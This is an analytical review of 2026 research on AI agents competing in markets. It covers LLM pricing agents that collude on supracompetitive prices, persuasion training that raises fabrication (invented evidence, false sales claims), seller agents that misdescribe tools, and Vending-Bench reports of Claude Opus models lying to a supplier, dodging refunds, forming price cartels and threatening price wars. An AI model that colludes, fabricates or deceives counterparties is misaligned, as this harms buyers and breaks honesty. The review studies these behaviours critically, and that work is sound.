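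| Who sets the prices | Average price | Buyers' share of surplus | Sellers' share of surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two standard algorithms, neither UCB | 0.124 | 91% | 9% |
| Two standard algorithms, at least one UCB | 0.158 | 78% | 22% |
| Two summary agents | 0.113 | 95% | 5% |
| Summary agent and a standard algorithm | 0.142 to 0.173 | 72% to 84% | 16% to 28% |
| Two raw-history agents | 0.322 | 15% | 85% |
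| Monopoly | 0.360 | 0% | 100% |

Buyers in this market take 1,000 units at any price up to 0.36, and each unit creates a surplus of 0.26, so the total surplus is always 260. With two raw-history agents, buyers get about 38 of the 260, but the high price doesn't reduce the total.

High prices destroy value when they lead some buyers to go without. Bichler and colleagues also tested the agents in Calvano and colleagues' market, which has two different products. Compared with competitive prices, raw-history agents cost buyers 37.8 a round. The firms gained 22.8 of this, and the other 15.0 was a deadweight loss, equal to 12.9 percent of total welfare. This is almost as much as the 13.7 percent lost when a single owner sets both prices. A summary agent that updates every 50 rounds reduced the loss to 0.8 percent.

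The summary agents differ from the raw-history agents in several ways, so Bichler and colleagues tested the features separately in the market with different products. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price, raw-history agents scored 0.97. Summarising the history lowered this to 0.53. Hiding the rival's prices instead lowered it to 0.56, but single runs ranged from about 0.25 to 0.93. Both changes together lowered it to 0.31, and the full summary design scored 0.14. Having agents output probabilities instead of a single price did not lower prices by itself.

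The agents' notes fit this pattern. When agents saw raw histories and rival prices, 96 to 99 percent of their notes discussed the rival, for example how to avoid a price war. When they saw summaries without rival prices, only 3 to 6 percent did. An agent that sees only its own results learns that a high price sold nothing and tries a lower one, so its prices gradually fall. If it also sees its rival's prices, it can guess that the rival will follow a cut, so it may decide not to make one.

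Hiding rivals' prices would be an unreliable remedy. In one run, a raw-history agent faced an agent that worked from summaries and could not see its rival's prices. The raw-history agent kept returning to a high price, and the other found it could sell profitably just below that price. Prices averaged 0.26, and buyers kept 39 percent of the surplus. When the second agent could see its rival's prices, the average rose to 0.356 and buyers kept 2 percent. Bichler and colleagues ran each of these mixed markets only once, so the results don't establish how often such outcomes occur.

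Firms may have reason to adopt either kind of agent. Against four standard algorithms, the summary agent earned 71 to 72 percent of all profit over 2,000 rounds, mostly by undercutting rivals that were still learning. A raw-history agent earned 63 percent in a single shorter run against one of those algorithms, but only 29 percent against another that could calculate from the agent's prices what every alternative price would have earned.

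### More sellers and different agents

Most of these experiments have only two sellers, and collusion should be harder with more. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, ran repeated pricing games with DeepSeek-R1, an open-source language model. Two agents instructed to maximise long-run profit charged 22 percent more than the competitive price. This markup rose to 36 percent with three agents, then fell to 11 percent with four and 3 percent with five.

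Differences between two agents also lowered prices. The markup was 10 percent when one agent pursued only immediate profit, 7 percent when one had less access to its rival's past prices, and 2 to 8 percent when one was a Q-learning program. Pairing a larger version of the model with a smaller one made almost no difference, because the larger one led and the smaller one followed. But in one run by Bichler and colleagues, four raw-history agents settled at the maximum price. The number of sellers matters, but no particular number guarantees competition.

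Some sellers will also keep setting prices by hand. Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025), in *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems*, prove that even one of them can bring prices down. They model the AI agents as playing a Nash equilibrium, so no agent gains by changing its strategy. One seller then replaces its agent with a person who follows a no-regret rule, which in the long run earns her about as much as the best fixed price would have earned against the prices her rivals actually set.

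For illustration, ten sellers with no costs could charge up to 1 and share a total profit of 1 a round, so a typical seller earns about 0.1. If switching to the simple rule paid much more than that, the agents would not have been in equilibrium. A fixed price of 0.5 could therefore have won at most a fifth of the rounds, which means that in at least four fifths some rival charged 0.5 or less. Applying the same reasoning to every possible price gives a limit on the average market price:

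(1 + ln N)/N,

where N is the number of sellers. The limit is 0.33 for ten sellers and 0.52 for five, but 0.85 for two, which is little protection. It applies when the person replaces an agent that earned no more than the median profit. If M sellers switch, whichever they are, the limit is M/e^(M−1), which is 0.41 for three and 0.09 for five.

The guarantee disappears if the remaining agents can tell who has switched and adapt. Prices can then stay high with any number of sellers. This exception seems important for language models, which can revise their approach whenever they reread the market's history. Collina and colleagues report that Normann and Sternberg (2022) and Werner (2024) found in laboratory experiments that prices rose as more sellers used algorithms. Schauer and Schnurr (2023) found that prices could be lower in mixed markets than in all-human markets, because humans and algorithms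 had trouble coordinating.

### When agents cut prices below cost

Other language-model agents have competed until most of them went bankrupt. In *Agent Bazaar*, Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) simulated a market in which five firms sell the same good for up to 365 days. Each firm starts with $500, buys stock at $1 a unit and sets a daily price. About 30 customers arrive each day, look at a few randomly chosen firms and buy from the cheapest. A firm pays $2 a day in overhead and a 5 percent tax on its cash, and it leaves the market for good when its money runs out.

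| Model running the firms | Bankruptcy rate | Final average price |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.87 | $3.42 |
| GPT 5.4 | 0.67 | $3.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.00 | $1.94 |

In these results, customers compared three firms, and each model was tested in three runs. Gemini's firms undercut each other until they were selling at a loss, and the survivors then raised their prices. GPT's firms followed a similar pattern. Buyers paid low prices at first but eventually paid more than three times the cost. Claude's firms settled on a price that kept all of them in business.

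Karten and colleagues tried to prevent the crash with "stabilizing firms", agents instructed to stay above cost and not follow competitors' price cuts. These agents also review their most successful past days before setting a price. The crash was worse when customers compared more firms, even though comparison should help them. When each customer saw only one firm, three stabilizing firms out of five kept the bankruptcy rate at 0.20 or lower for all three models. When customers compared three firms, Gemini's rate stayed above 0.80 with three stabilizing firms and fell to 0.07 only when all five were stabilizing. When customers compared all five firms, the rate was at least 0.65 for every model, even with five stabilizing firms.

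Reinforcement learning worked better. Karten and colleagues used it to train Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open model, in simulated markets against copies of the untrained model. Firm survival rose from 21 to 87 percent. Survival among the untrained competitors also rose, from zero to 68 percent, because they could stay in business without matching ever lower prices.

It is less clear that buyers gained. After training, the price settled near $2.00. If five firms share 30 customers equally, each sells six units a day, and the overhead adds $0.33 to the cost of each unit. A price of $1.33 would cover everything except the tax on cash. The score that Karten and colleagues use to compare models includes a "welfare" component, but this measures how many firms survive, and no part of the score measures what buyers pay. An agent that refuses to follow price cuts is stable by this standard, but a competition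 authority would worry about it.

### Why the experiments disagree

Gemini 3 Flash kept prices near the maximum in Bichler and colleagues' study, but most of the firms it ran in *Agent Bazaar* went bankrupt. The choice of model therefore does not explain the different results. The two markets differ in many other ways.

| | Raw-history agents selling identical goods | *Agent Bazaar* |
|---|---|---|
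| Number of sellers | Usually two | Five |
| Lowest possible price | Cost | Any price above zero |
| Costs apart from supply | None | $2 a day and 5% of cash |
| After a price war | Both sellers remain | Bankrupt sellers leave for good |
| History the agent sees | 100 rounds | 3 days |
| Demand | Fixed | Random |

The most important difference may be how low sellers can set their prices. In Bichler and colleagues' study, sellers cannot charge less than cost, so a price war brings no losses, and either agent can try a higher price in the next round. In *Agent Bazaar*, firms can sell at a loss, and a firm that outlasts the others becomes a monopolist, so firms have a reason to start a price war. The experiment does not show whether the agents planned this far ahead or simply failed to stop cutting prices.

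The tax on cash also gives firms little time to recover from mistakes. It takes $25 on the first day, more than a firm could earn from six sales at any price below $5.50. A firm that sees only three days of history may not notice that its own price cut set off the losses that followed. Even without these problems, collusion is hard with five sellers, as Keppo and colleagues found.

Raw-history agents keep prices high even for the identical goods, whose buyers always choose the cheapest seller, so customers' comparisons cannot be the whole explanation. Running *Agent Bazaar* with two firms and a 100-day history, or letting the raw-history agents sell at a loss, would help separate these causes.

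The opposite outcomes may also need different remedies. Public price histories could help agents collude in a stable market with few sellers, so a marketplace might delay publishing the histories or publish only summaries. In a market where sellers can fail, protecting competition may depend more on letting new firms enter, since an entrant can undercut a survivor that charges $3.42 for something that costs $1. *Agent Bazaar* has no new entrants, which probably makes the high prices after a crash last longer than they would in a market that is easy to join.

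### Evidence from real markets

Automated sellers have competed against each other for years. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites 2016 research that found repricing programs widespread on Amazon Marketplace. Most of these programs are much simpler than language models, so field studies of them are only indirect evidence about newer agents.

The best-known field study is *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), on German petrol stations. Keppo and colleagues summarise it as finding that algorithmic pricing raised stations' margins only where all local competitors had adopted it. This suggests weaker competition, because software that merely forecast demand better should help a station whether or not its rivals use it. However, Assad and colleagues had no list of adopters and inferred adoption from sudden changes in how stations priced. Margin data also cannot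 distinguish software that learned to punish price cuts from software that followed a vendor's rules for matching rivals quickly.

Musolff (2022), studying online sellers, also concludes that algorithmic pricing makes tacit collusion easier. Fish and colleagues cite broader evidence from Adams, Fang and colleagues (2026) that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. Both this faster growth and the higher profits that Adams, Liu and Miller found among adopters could have causes other than weaker competition. The petrol study provides stronger evidence of weaker competition because it compares places where some rivals adopted with places where all of them did.

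Enforcement has mainly targeted information sharing between competitors, as in the US Justice Department's case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The case does not show that independent agents learn to collude, because the landlords were using a common supplier. Keppo and colleagues restricted one agent's data in an experiment, and their results suggest that limits on sharing could lower prices.

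Collusion between independent agents is harder to prosecute, because a principal may not know what its agent is doing. In 2024, ChatGPT told Fish and colleagues that it would not lead a merchant to collude, although agents based on GPT-4 had charged supracompetitive prices in their experiments. In May 2026, Daniel Glad, a Justice Department official, warned companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance".

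No field study has measured how language-model agents affect prices. Delta Air Lines uses generative AI to set some domestic fares, but Keppo and colleagues note that such deployments are too recent to have produced large-scale public data. Even when such data exist, average prices will not be enough to identify collusion. Bichler and colleagues point out that the same average could come from a stable high price, a cycle of cuts and increases, or one seller steadily undercutting another. To tell these patterns apart, researchers would need marketplaces' records of individual transactions, which outsiders usually do not have.

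## Does training models to win customers make them deceptive?

Unlike pricing agents, which compete through a single number, agents that write sales copy compete through claims, which can be false. A developer who wants such an agent to sell more can show customers several drafts and train the model on the ones they prefer. If exaggeration sells and customers can't check the claims, this training may teach the model to exaggerate, even if nobody asks it to lie.

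### Training on an audience's choices

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested this on two small open models of about eight billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon descriptions of electronics, campaign speeches from the biographies of congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing. El and Zou instructed the models to write persuasive text that stayed true to the source.

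For each training item, the model wrote two versions. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini then simulated 20 audience members, who commented on both versions and chose one. The personas included Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and the washed-up actor from *Galaxy Quest*.

El and Zou used two training methods. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the version of a pitch that most of the audience chose, along with the reasoning the model wrote beforehand, and discards the other version. Text feedback does the same but also trains the model to predict each audience member's comments, which might help it learn which parts of a pitch appealed to people.

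The audience then compared texts from the trained and untrained models. After rejection fine-tuning, Llama's sales pitches won 56.3 percent of these comparisons, 6.3 points more than an even split. El and Zou describe this as a 6.3 percent increase in sales, but every simulated customer had to buy one of the two products. The figure therefore measures sales taken from a rival and doesn't show whether total sales would grow.

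El and Zou also had 38 people compare pitches for 49 products. Participants preferred the version from the Llama model trained with text feedback in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2 percent. The simulation had predicted 55.9 percent, so the artificial audience's preferences seem to match people's well. The significance test treats all 925 choices as independent, although each participant made about 24, so the result is less certain than it looks. Participants chose the pitch that would make them more likely to buy, and did not judge whether it was accurate.

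### Small counts behind large percentages

Another OpenAI model, gpt-4o, checked the texts for harm. It counted a post as disinformation if the post contained any number that was missing from the source. This test detects an invented death toll but misses an invented quotation, and it also counts true figures from the trained model's training data. In one example, a news article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, and the trained model's post gave the number as 80. The sales test was broader and covered any unfair or deceptive practice. One trained model advertised a watch case as "soft and flexible silicone", which may have been true, but the product description did not mention silicone.

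The table shows the percentage of texts that the grader flagged.

| Type of harm | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | Qwen, text feedback | Llama, untrained | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Llama, text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Disinformation in speeches | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
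| Populist language in speeches | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
| Encouragement of unsafe acts in posts | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

The paper's most striking result is a 188.6 percent rise in disinformation in Qwen's posts, from 1.66 to 4.79 percent, or from 17 to 49 posts out of 1,024. The same training reduced disinformation in Llama's posts from 7.78 to 5.53 percent, even though the audience liked the posts more than before. The two models ended up with fairly similar rates, so perhaps the audience preferred a moderate number of figures to as many as possible.

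The reported 14.0 percent rise in misrepresentation in Llama's sales pitches is an increase from about 23 pitches to 27, which could easily arise by chance. By a rough calculation that treats each text as independent, only the increases in Qwen's posts are clearly too large to be chance. El and Zou's error estimates come from grading the same texts three times, so they can't rule out chance. However, harm increased in 18 of the 20 comparisons between a trained model and its untrained version. That would be unlikely if training had no effect, although the comparisons overlap, which weakens this evidence.

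The pattern was weaker with a second simulated audience, whose members El and Zou described by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Training still made the texts more popular, but harm increased in only 13 of 20 comparisons. On average, populist language rose by 19.3 percent and misrepresentation by 18.0 percent, while disinformation in speeches did not change and encouragement of unsafe acts fell by 5.7 percent. El and Zou accept that the effect depends on the audience and the type of harm.

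The grader may also have made mistakes. Human labels matched the grader's on 18 of 20 sales pitches, but this sample is too small to rule out a false-alarm rate of a few percent. Since the grader flagged about one pitch in 50, false alarms at that rate could account for most of its flags.

### Mismatched gains and harms

The paper's abstract pairs each gain in popularity with an increase in harm, but for two of the three tasks, the paired figures come from different training runs.

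| Task | Reported gain | Source of the gain | Reported harm | Source of the harm | Harm in the run that produced the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3 points | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Misrepresentation +14.0% | Llama, text feedback | +5.7% |
| Elections | 4.9 points | Llama, text feedback | Disinformation +22.3%, populism +12.5% | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | +26.2%, +8.5% |
| Social media | 7.5 points | Qwen, text feedback | Disinformation +188.6%, unsafe acts +16.3% | Qwen, text feedback | Same figures |

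The correct figure for election disinformation is higher than the reported one, so the mismatches do not consistently exaggerate the harm. But they make it look as if each gain came with the stated harm. The abstract that El and Zou presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning contains the same pairs.

Some results do not show a clear trade-off between honesty and success. Rejection fine-tuning raised misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches by 57.1 percent, from about 9 pitches to 15, but their win rate rose by only 0.08 points. Llama's posts became more popular and contained less disinformation.

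El and Zou also report a strong correlation between gains and harms in 8 of 10 combinations of model and harm. Each combination has at most three data points, and one of them is the untrained model, where both changes are zero by definition. If training increases both popularity and harm at all, the correlation will usually be positive. A more informative test would be whether the pitches the grader flagged won more often than the others.

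### Competing and optimising for approval

El and Zou attribute the harm to market competition, but their training involves no competing sellers. Both drafts come from the same model, and a monopolist could use the same procedure to test two versions of an advertisement. No rival adapts, no seller goes out of business and no customer can refuse both offers. The experiment therefore tests the effect of training a model towards whatever its audience prefers. Competition is one reason for firms to do this, but a monopolist could also do it to sell more.

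The remedy depends on whether models become dishonest only because they are optimised for approval or also because of competition. If optimisation for approval is enough, a market with fewer rivals would have the same problem, and developers would need to change what they reward. If competition makes the problem worse, the structure of the market matters too.

In theory, competition could make dishonesty more profitable, just as publishers gain more from clickbait when they can take readers from rivals. It could also make dishonesty less profitable, because honest competitors have a reason to expose lies.

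An experiment could separate the two causes by giving the same model the same products, audience and amount of training under four conditions:

1. Shoppers see one pitch and either buy or leave, and the model trains on the pitches that sell best.
2. Shoppers choose between the model's pitch, a rival pitch that never changes, and buying nothing.
3. Several models train against one another, and shoppers can still buy nothing.
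4. The experimenter picks the winning drafts at random.

If dishonesty rose as much in the first condition as in the third, optimisation for approval would be enough to explain the increase. If it rose more in the third, rivalry would be adding to it. The fourth condition would show how much of the increase comes from fine-tuning itself, which may be what changed Qwen's sales pitches without making them more popular.

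*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to real rivalry. Its agents bid against each other for contracts, then rewrite their strategies after seeing what the rival did. One agent, which ran on Qwen3-Max and had explicit permission to deceive, won 12 percent of its bids before revising its strategy and 56 percent afterwards. It also made more false claims. Even without that permission, agents made at least one false claim in 84 to 94 percent of single-turn bids before learning anything, so there was little room for the rate to rise. Ying and colleagues call deception "evolutionarily stable", but each agent revised its strategy only once. The experiment also had no condition in which agents learned without a rival.

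### Why persuasion training rewards fabrication

A model can learn to fabricate with no competitor present. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026), one model played a prosecutor and another a juror, using criminal trials held at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. The prosecutor received a fixed list of evidence, so an AI auditor could check its claims against the record. The prosecutor addressed the juror three times, and each time the juror estimated the probability that the defendant was guilty.

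The researchers trained the four- and eight-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and training shifts it towards those that score best. The score was the juror's final probability minus the starting one, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

Training increased the average change in a stubborn juror's belief, which started at 10 percent, from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger one. Fabricated claims rose from about one per case to more than six. In a case about a sailor's stolen bag, set decades before surveillance video existed, the smaller model invented a handwritten note and surveillance video from a pub. The trained models also fabricated more when they played a house seller and a nutritionist, roles they had not trained for.

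A prosecutor can raise its score by inventing evidence. Suppose each strong piece of evidence multiplies the odds of guilt by nine, and the record contains only one such piece. The stubborn juror starts at odds of 1 to 9, so the real evidence raises the probability of guilt to 50 percent, and an honest prosecutor scores 0.40. Inventing a second piece raises the probability to 90 percent and the score to 0.80. The juror gives the invention full weight because it cannot see the record and is told that any evidence the prosecutor reveals "is always true".

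With a neutral juror who starts at 50 percent, the real evidence alone raises the probability to 90 percent, and the invented evidence adds only about 9 percentage points. This fits the results after training, when the smaller model used false information in nearly every case against a stubborn juror but in 73 percent of cases against a neutral one.

Most shoppers don't believe everything in an advertisement, so fabrication probably wins fewer sales in real markets than in simulated ones. But a shopper who can't inspect a charger has to rely on the seller's description, much as a simulated customer does.

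Across 8,800 conversations, fabrication, misrepresentation and telling the juror what to believe were among the strategies most strongly associated with larger changes in belief. Logical argument, an honest method, was also associated with larger changes. Because the score depends only on how much the juror's belief changes, training reinforces whichever effective strategy the model uses first.

### Error or deceit

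A false claim is a lie only if the speaker believes it is false. To find out whether the prosecutors were lying, Wei, Desai and colleagues collected 100 fabricated claims from each of three stages of training and asked the models whether the claims were accurate. They asked either outside the trial or during it, as a question from the judge.

The models sometimes accepted fabrications as true, so some of the false claims were probably honest mistakes. They did this more often during the trial than outside it. Training made the fabrications more obvious, but it also made the models worse at recognising them. The number of honest mistakes is hard to estimate, because a model that endorses a false claim in front of the judge may just be defending its case.

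Wei, Desai and colleagues trained the models to recognise fabrications with almost perfect accuracy, but the number of misleading or coercive strategies per case hardly changed. If errors were the main cause of these strategies, the training should have prevented many of them.

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) avoids the problem by first checking that an agent knows the truth. A customer-service agent reads a company's policy and a customer's record, then answers a neutral question, such as whether the customer is entitled to a refund. If it answers correctly, it then deals with the customer under private instructions that favour the company. Training on these cases with rewards that favoured the company did not raise the rate of lying beyond noise, and training for honesty lowered it.

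Rewarding a model for serving a business therefore does not always teach it to lie. The simulated customers in this study could look up the policy, whereas the juror could not check the evidence. This may explain the different results, since lying earns less reward when the other side can detect it. Denying a refund that a written policy guarantees is also a more blatant lie than adding a false detail to a sales pitch.

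### Safeguards and their cost

Wei, Desai and colleagues also tested ways to keep the prosecutor honest. A prompt that listed 31 permitted and 11 forbidden strategies reduced the use of forbidden ones by 6 percent in the smaller model and 14 percent in the larger one. Also training the models on clean examples written by GPT-5.4-mini increased the reductions to 45 and 16 percent, respectively. Much of this benefit disappeared once the models were trained on belief change alone. In some cases, the model correctly identified the forbidden strategies in its reasoning but used them anyway.

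Penalties worked better. During training, the AI auditor subtracted 0.3 from the score for each forbidden strategy it found. Combining penalties with the detailed prompt and the clean examples worked best.

| Training method | Forbidden strategies, smaller model | Forbidden strategies, larger model | Change in juror's belief, smaller model | Change in juror's belief, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
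| Belief change alone | Over 25% more | Over 25% more | +76% | +132% |
| Prompt and penalties | −57% | −55% | +27% | +26% |
| Prompt, clean examples and penalties | −72% | −61% | +31% | +49% |

The percentages in the last two columns show how much more persuasive the models became during training. Models with all three safeguards improved only about two fifths as much as models trained on belief change alone. This comparison is approximate because the models started from different prompts, and some had already trained on clean examples. If the same were true of sales, a firm that used these safeguards would lose customers to one that did not, which is the disadvantage the selection argument requires.

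The penalties mostly reduced coercive strategies, such as dictating what the juror should conclude. Fabrication and distortion were harder to remove, perhaps partly because the auditor recorded only whether the prosecutor used a strategy, so six fabricated claims drew the same penalty as one. In the example above, the invented evidence raises the probability by 0.40 and incurs a penalty of 0.30, so the prosecutor would still gain from using it, and further inventions would add no penalty. A penalty for each false claim might work better.

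### A seller agent on real websites

*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports a large field trial of Javo, a seller agent that Tannenbaum's company sells. Javo is a version of Qwen3-32B trained on 4.6 million commercial conversations. Part of the training favoured replies after which customers moved closer to buying over replies after which they stalled or left. Other examples taught Javo not to invent discounts or product claims, and a filter checked its statements about prices, discounts and policies before customers saw them.

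The trial ran on 100 websites from May to September 2026 and included 14.8 million visitors. It randomly assigned each visitor to a site with no agent, with Javo, or with GPT-5.2 in an identical chat window. On 20 sites, some visitors could chat with the company's human sales staff instead.

Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10.0 percent compared with no agent (95 percent confidence interval 5.1 to 14.9). Among visitors who used the chat, it produced 21.6 percent more orders, bookings or sales leads than GPT-5.2. It did about as well as the human staff and cost $0.06 per conversation, compared with $3.40 for the staff. The trial did not track rival sellers, so some of the extra revenue may have come from customers who would otherwise have bought from them.

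Tannenbaum measured honesty by having auditors check messages for unsupported claims without knowing which agent wrote them. The auditors found such claims in 0.15 percent of Javo's messages and 0.56 percent of GPT-5.2's. At the typical conversation length, about one in 170 Javo chats and one in 60 GPT-5.2 chats contained one. The auditors also looked for pressure tactics, such as false claims of limited stock, and found very few from either agent.

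The evidence on customers' later satisfaction is more limited. Customers rated chats with Javo 4.42 out of 5 and chats with human staff 4.43, but they gave these ratings before using what they bought. Four percent of orders made with Javo available ended in a return, compared with 4.1 percent on sites with no agent, and cancellations and complaints were also slightly lower. Tannenbaum did not measure repeat purchases, which would show whether customers still trusted the seller. Return rates also miss false claims that customers never discover, such as a fake safety certificate for a charger.

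If the results are reliable, a firm can train an agent to sell more without making it noticeably dishonest, as long as it also trains and filters for honesty. The honesty training may lower performance only slightly. On a benchmark with simulated customers, Javo scored 7.01 out of 10, and a version trained without the honesty examples scored 7.13. But the trial with real customers did not include that version or the original Qwen model, so it cannot show what sales training does by itself.

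There are also reasons to doubt the results. Tannenbaum does not claim that the study had an independent statistical review or was publicly registered. The plan counted Javo as no worse than human staff if it fell short by up to 10 percent, but the results section uses a limit of 7 percent. Javo passes under either limit, so the inconsistency does not change the conclusion.

The revenue figures are harder to explain. Revenue per visitor was 16.9 percent higher with Javo than with GPT-5.2, but only 10.0 percent higher than with no agent. This implies that the GPT-5.2 agent reduced revenue by about 6 percent compared with no agent. That would be surprising, since Tannenbaum cites a 2025 field experiment by Fang and colleagues in which an AI chatbot raised a retailer's sales by 16.3 percent.

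Because the two chat windows were identical, the whole 16.9 percent difference must also have come from the 8 percent of visitors who used the chat. If orders were about the same size with both agents, those visitors would have to account for more than three quarters of all revenue. Javo might instead have persuaded customers to place much larger orders, but someone outside the company would need to check the sales data to find out.

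## Do competing agents mislead others without being trained to?

Most firms will probably give a general-purpose model a goal rather than train their own seller agent, so the agent's honesty will depend on training unrelated to their products. In 2026, several research groups gave unmodified models a reason to mislead someone and recorded what they did.

### Rival descriptions of real tools

A coding agent that needs a product's price from Amazon can call a data tool, a small program that fetches such data for a fee. Many vendors sell these tools, and the agent chooses among them by reading their descriptions. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built an experimental market from ten real tools for Amazon and ten for Instagram, all from the online store Apify.

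The researchers first ran every tool on thirty products or accounts and recorded which of twelve fields, such as the price or the bestseller rank, it returned. They therefore knew in advance which tools could answer each of 360 questions per platform. The best Amazon tool could answer 92 percent of the Amazon questions, while four, including a database of sellers' contact details, could answer none. A buyer that picked tools at random would succeed on 28 percent of these questions, and one that always picked a suitable tool would succeed on 98 percent.

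The buyer agents were Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI. For each question, they saw descriptions of ten tools in random order, each at most 300 characters long, without names, prices or reviews. Each tool also had a seller agent, which received the vendor's original description and one real output record. It could see its rivals' descriptions and how often buyers had picked each tool in the last round. Its one-sentence objective was to be selected more often in the next round. The prompt included nothing about honesty or exaggeration. The seller could rewrite its description or leave it unchanged. Each market ran for 20 rounds, and all ten sellers in a market used the same model.

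An AI judge listed the fields that each description claimed, and the researchers checked each one. They called a claim unsupported if the field was missing from the output record the seller had seen, and an overclaim if the tool had returned the field for fewer than half of the thirty targets. For example, a tool's sample record might include a bestseller rank even though the tool finds the rank for only ten of the thirty targets. A seller that advertises the rank is then making an inaccurate claim in good faith. If the record contains no rank, the seller has much less excuse for claiming it, although it might still guess that the rank would appear for other targets.

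The table shows averages over the last five rounds and, for comparison, the vendors' own descriptions before the first rewrite. Where a cell gives a range, the two figures are for the two buyer agents.

| Who wrote the descriptions | Unsupported claims per description, Amazon | Best tool's share of choices, Amazon | Buyers' success, Amazon | Buyers' success, Instagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendors | 0.5 | 63% | 87–89% | 74–80% |
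| Claude Opus 5 | 0.5 | 70% | 91–92% | 78–92% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.5–0.7 | 49% | 83–93% | 89–92% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.6–0.7 | 47% | 89–94% | 90–93% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.6 | 21% | 87–90% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4.1–4.9 | 11% | 29–31% | 40% |

All five models claimed more fields than the vendors had. On Amazon, overclaims rose from 0.4 per description to between 0.9 and 1.6 with four of the models, and to 5.6 with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Unsupported claims barely rose with those four models, so most of their inaccuracy seems to come from relying too heavily on a single record. Their rewriting often helped buyers, because a list of named fields makes it easier to tell capable tools apart. Success ended higher than it began in 11 of the four models' 16 markets.

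The Gemini sellers listed fields their records did not contain and copied the wording of the most popular descriptions. In one Amazon round, six tools opened with the same sentence. Buyers could no longer tell the tools apart, and for 61 to 79 percent of questions they took the first one on a randomly ordered list. Average success fell from 89 to about 30 percent on Amazon and from 77 to 40 percent on Instagram.

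The database of sellers' contact details could not do the job buyers needed, and they chose it only when its seller described it falsely. At first, its Gemini seller described it more or less accurately, and no buyer chose it. From the fourth round, the seller presented it as a tool for fetching product details, and buyers chose it up to 53 times a round. The seller went back to describing a contact database in rounds 8 and 14, and each time buyers stopped choosing the tool until the false description returned. With the same buyer agent, the sellers on the other four models finished the run describing a contact database and won no business.

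Buyers made exactly 360 choices a round, so the sellers could not gain as a group, and any seller's gain was business taken from another. Under DeepSeek's model, the vendor of the best Amazon tool lost two thirds of its business, but buyers lost little because they chose other tools that could answer. Under Gemini, buyers lost too, because many of their choices went to tools that could answer almost nothing.

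Each question in this market also went to a buyer agent with no memory of earlier questions, so a useless tool never lost customers when it failed. A buyer that kept a record of failed calls would probably have stopped using the contact database quickly.

Tang and colleagues then changed the sellers' prompt in shorter runs on Amazon, with Claude Code as the buyer. With Gemini as the seller, buyers' success rate in the later rounds was 41 percent under the original prompt. It was 94 percent when the prompt also told sellers to claim only what their tool returned, and 30 percent when it told them that their revenue depended entirely on being selected. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the seller, the rate was 92 or 93 percent under all three prompts.

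Asking for honesty does not always work this well. Tang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Yang, Fan and colleagues, *Paying for Honesty without Knowing the Truth*, in which merchant agents told to beat a rival claimed features that their simulated products lacked, even when they were also told to be honest. The prompt in *Toolflation* did not mention rivals. An explicit order to win may make agents less likely to follow a request for honesty, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

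### Price-fixing among vending machines

The testing company Andon Labs has put many models in charge of simulated vending machines. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the version in which a single agent runs a machine for a simulated year and deals with suppliers who may try to cheat it. Vending-Bench Arena puts several agents, usually four, at the same location. Each starts with $500, sets its own prices and tries to maximise its own profit. The agents can email each other and trade goods, and customers almost always buy the cheapest product.

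Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 behaved badly in both the single-agent test and the Arena. According to Claude World's summary of Andon's report, it falsely told a supplier that it ordered more than 500 units a month exclusively from him, and got a 40 percent discount. It also avoided paying refunds and listed this among the year's successes. These episodes seem to come from the single-agent test, where it had no rivals. In the Arena, it recruited all three competitors into a price cartel. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an email in which Opus 4.6 asked a rival to charge $2.50 for ordinary items and $3.00 for water.

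Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports similar conduct by the next version, Opus 4.7. Andon Labs found no deception by Opus 4.8, but it still fixed prices. In one run, it considered whether another agent might report it for collusion, concluded that the simulation allowed collusion, and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34 percent. It also often threatened a price war against agents that undercut the agreed price.

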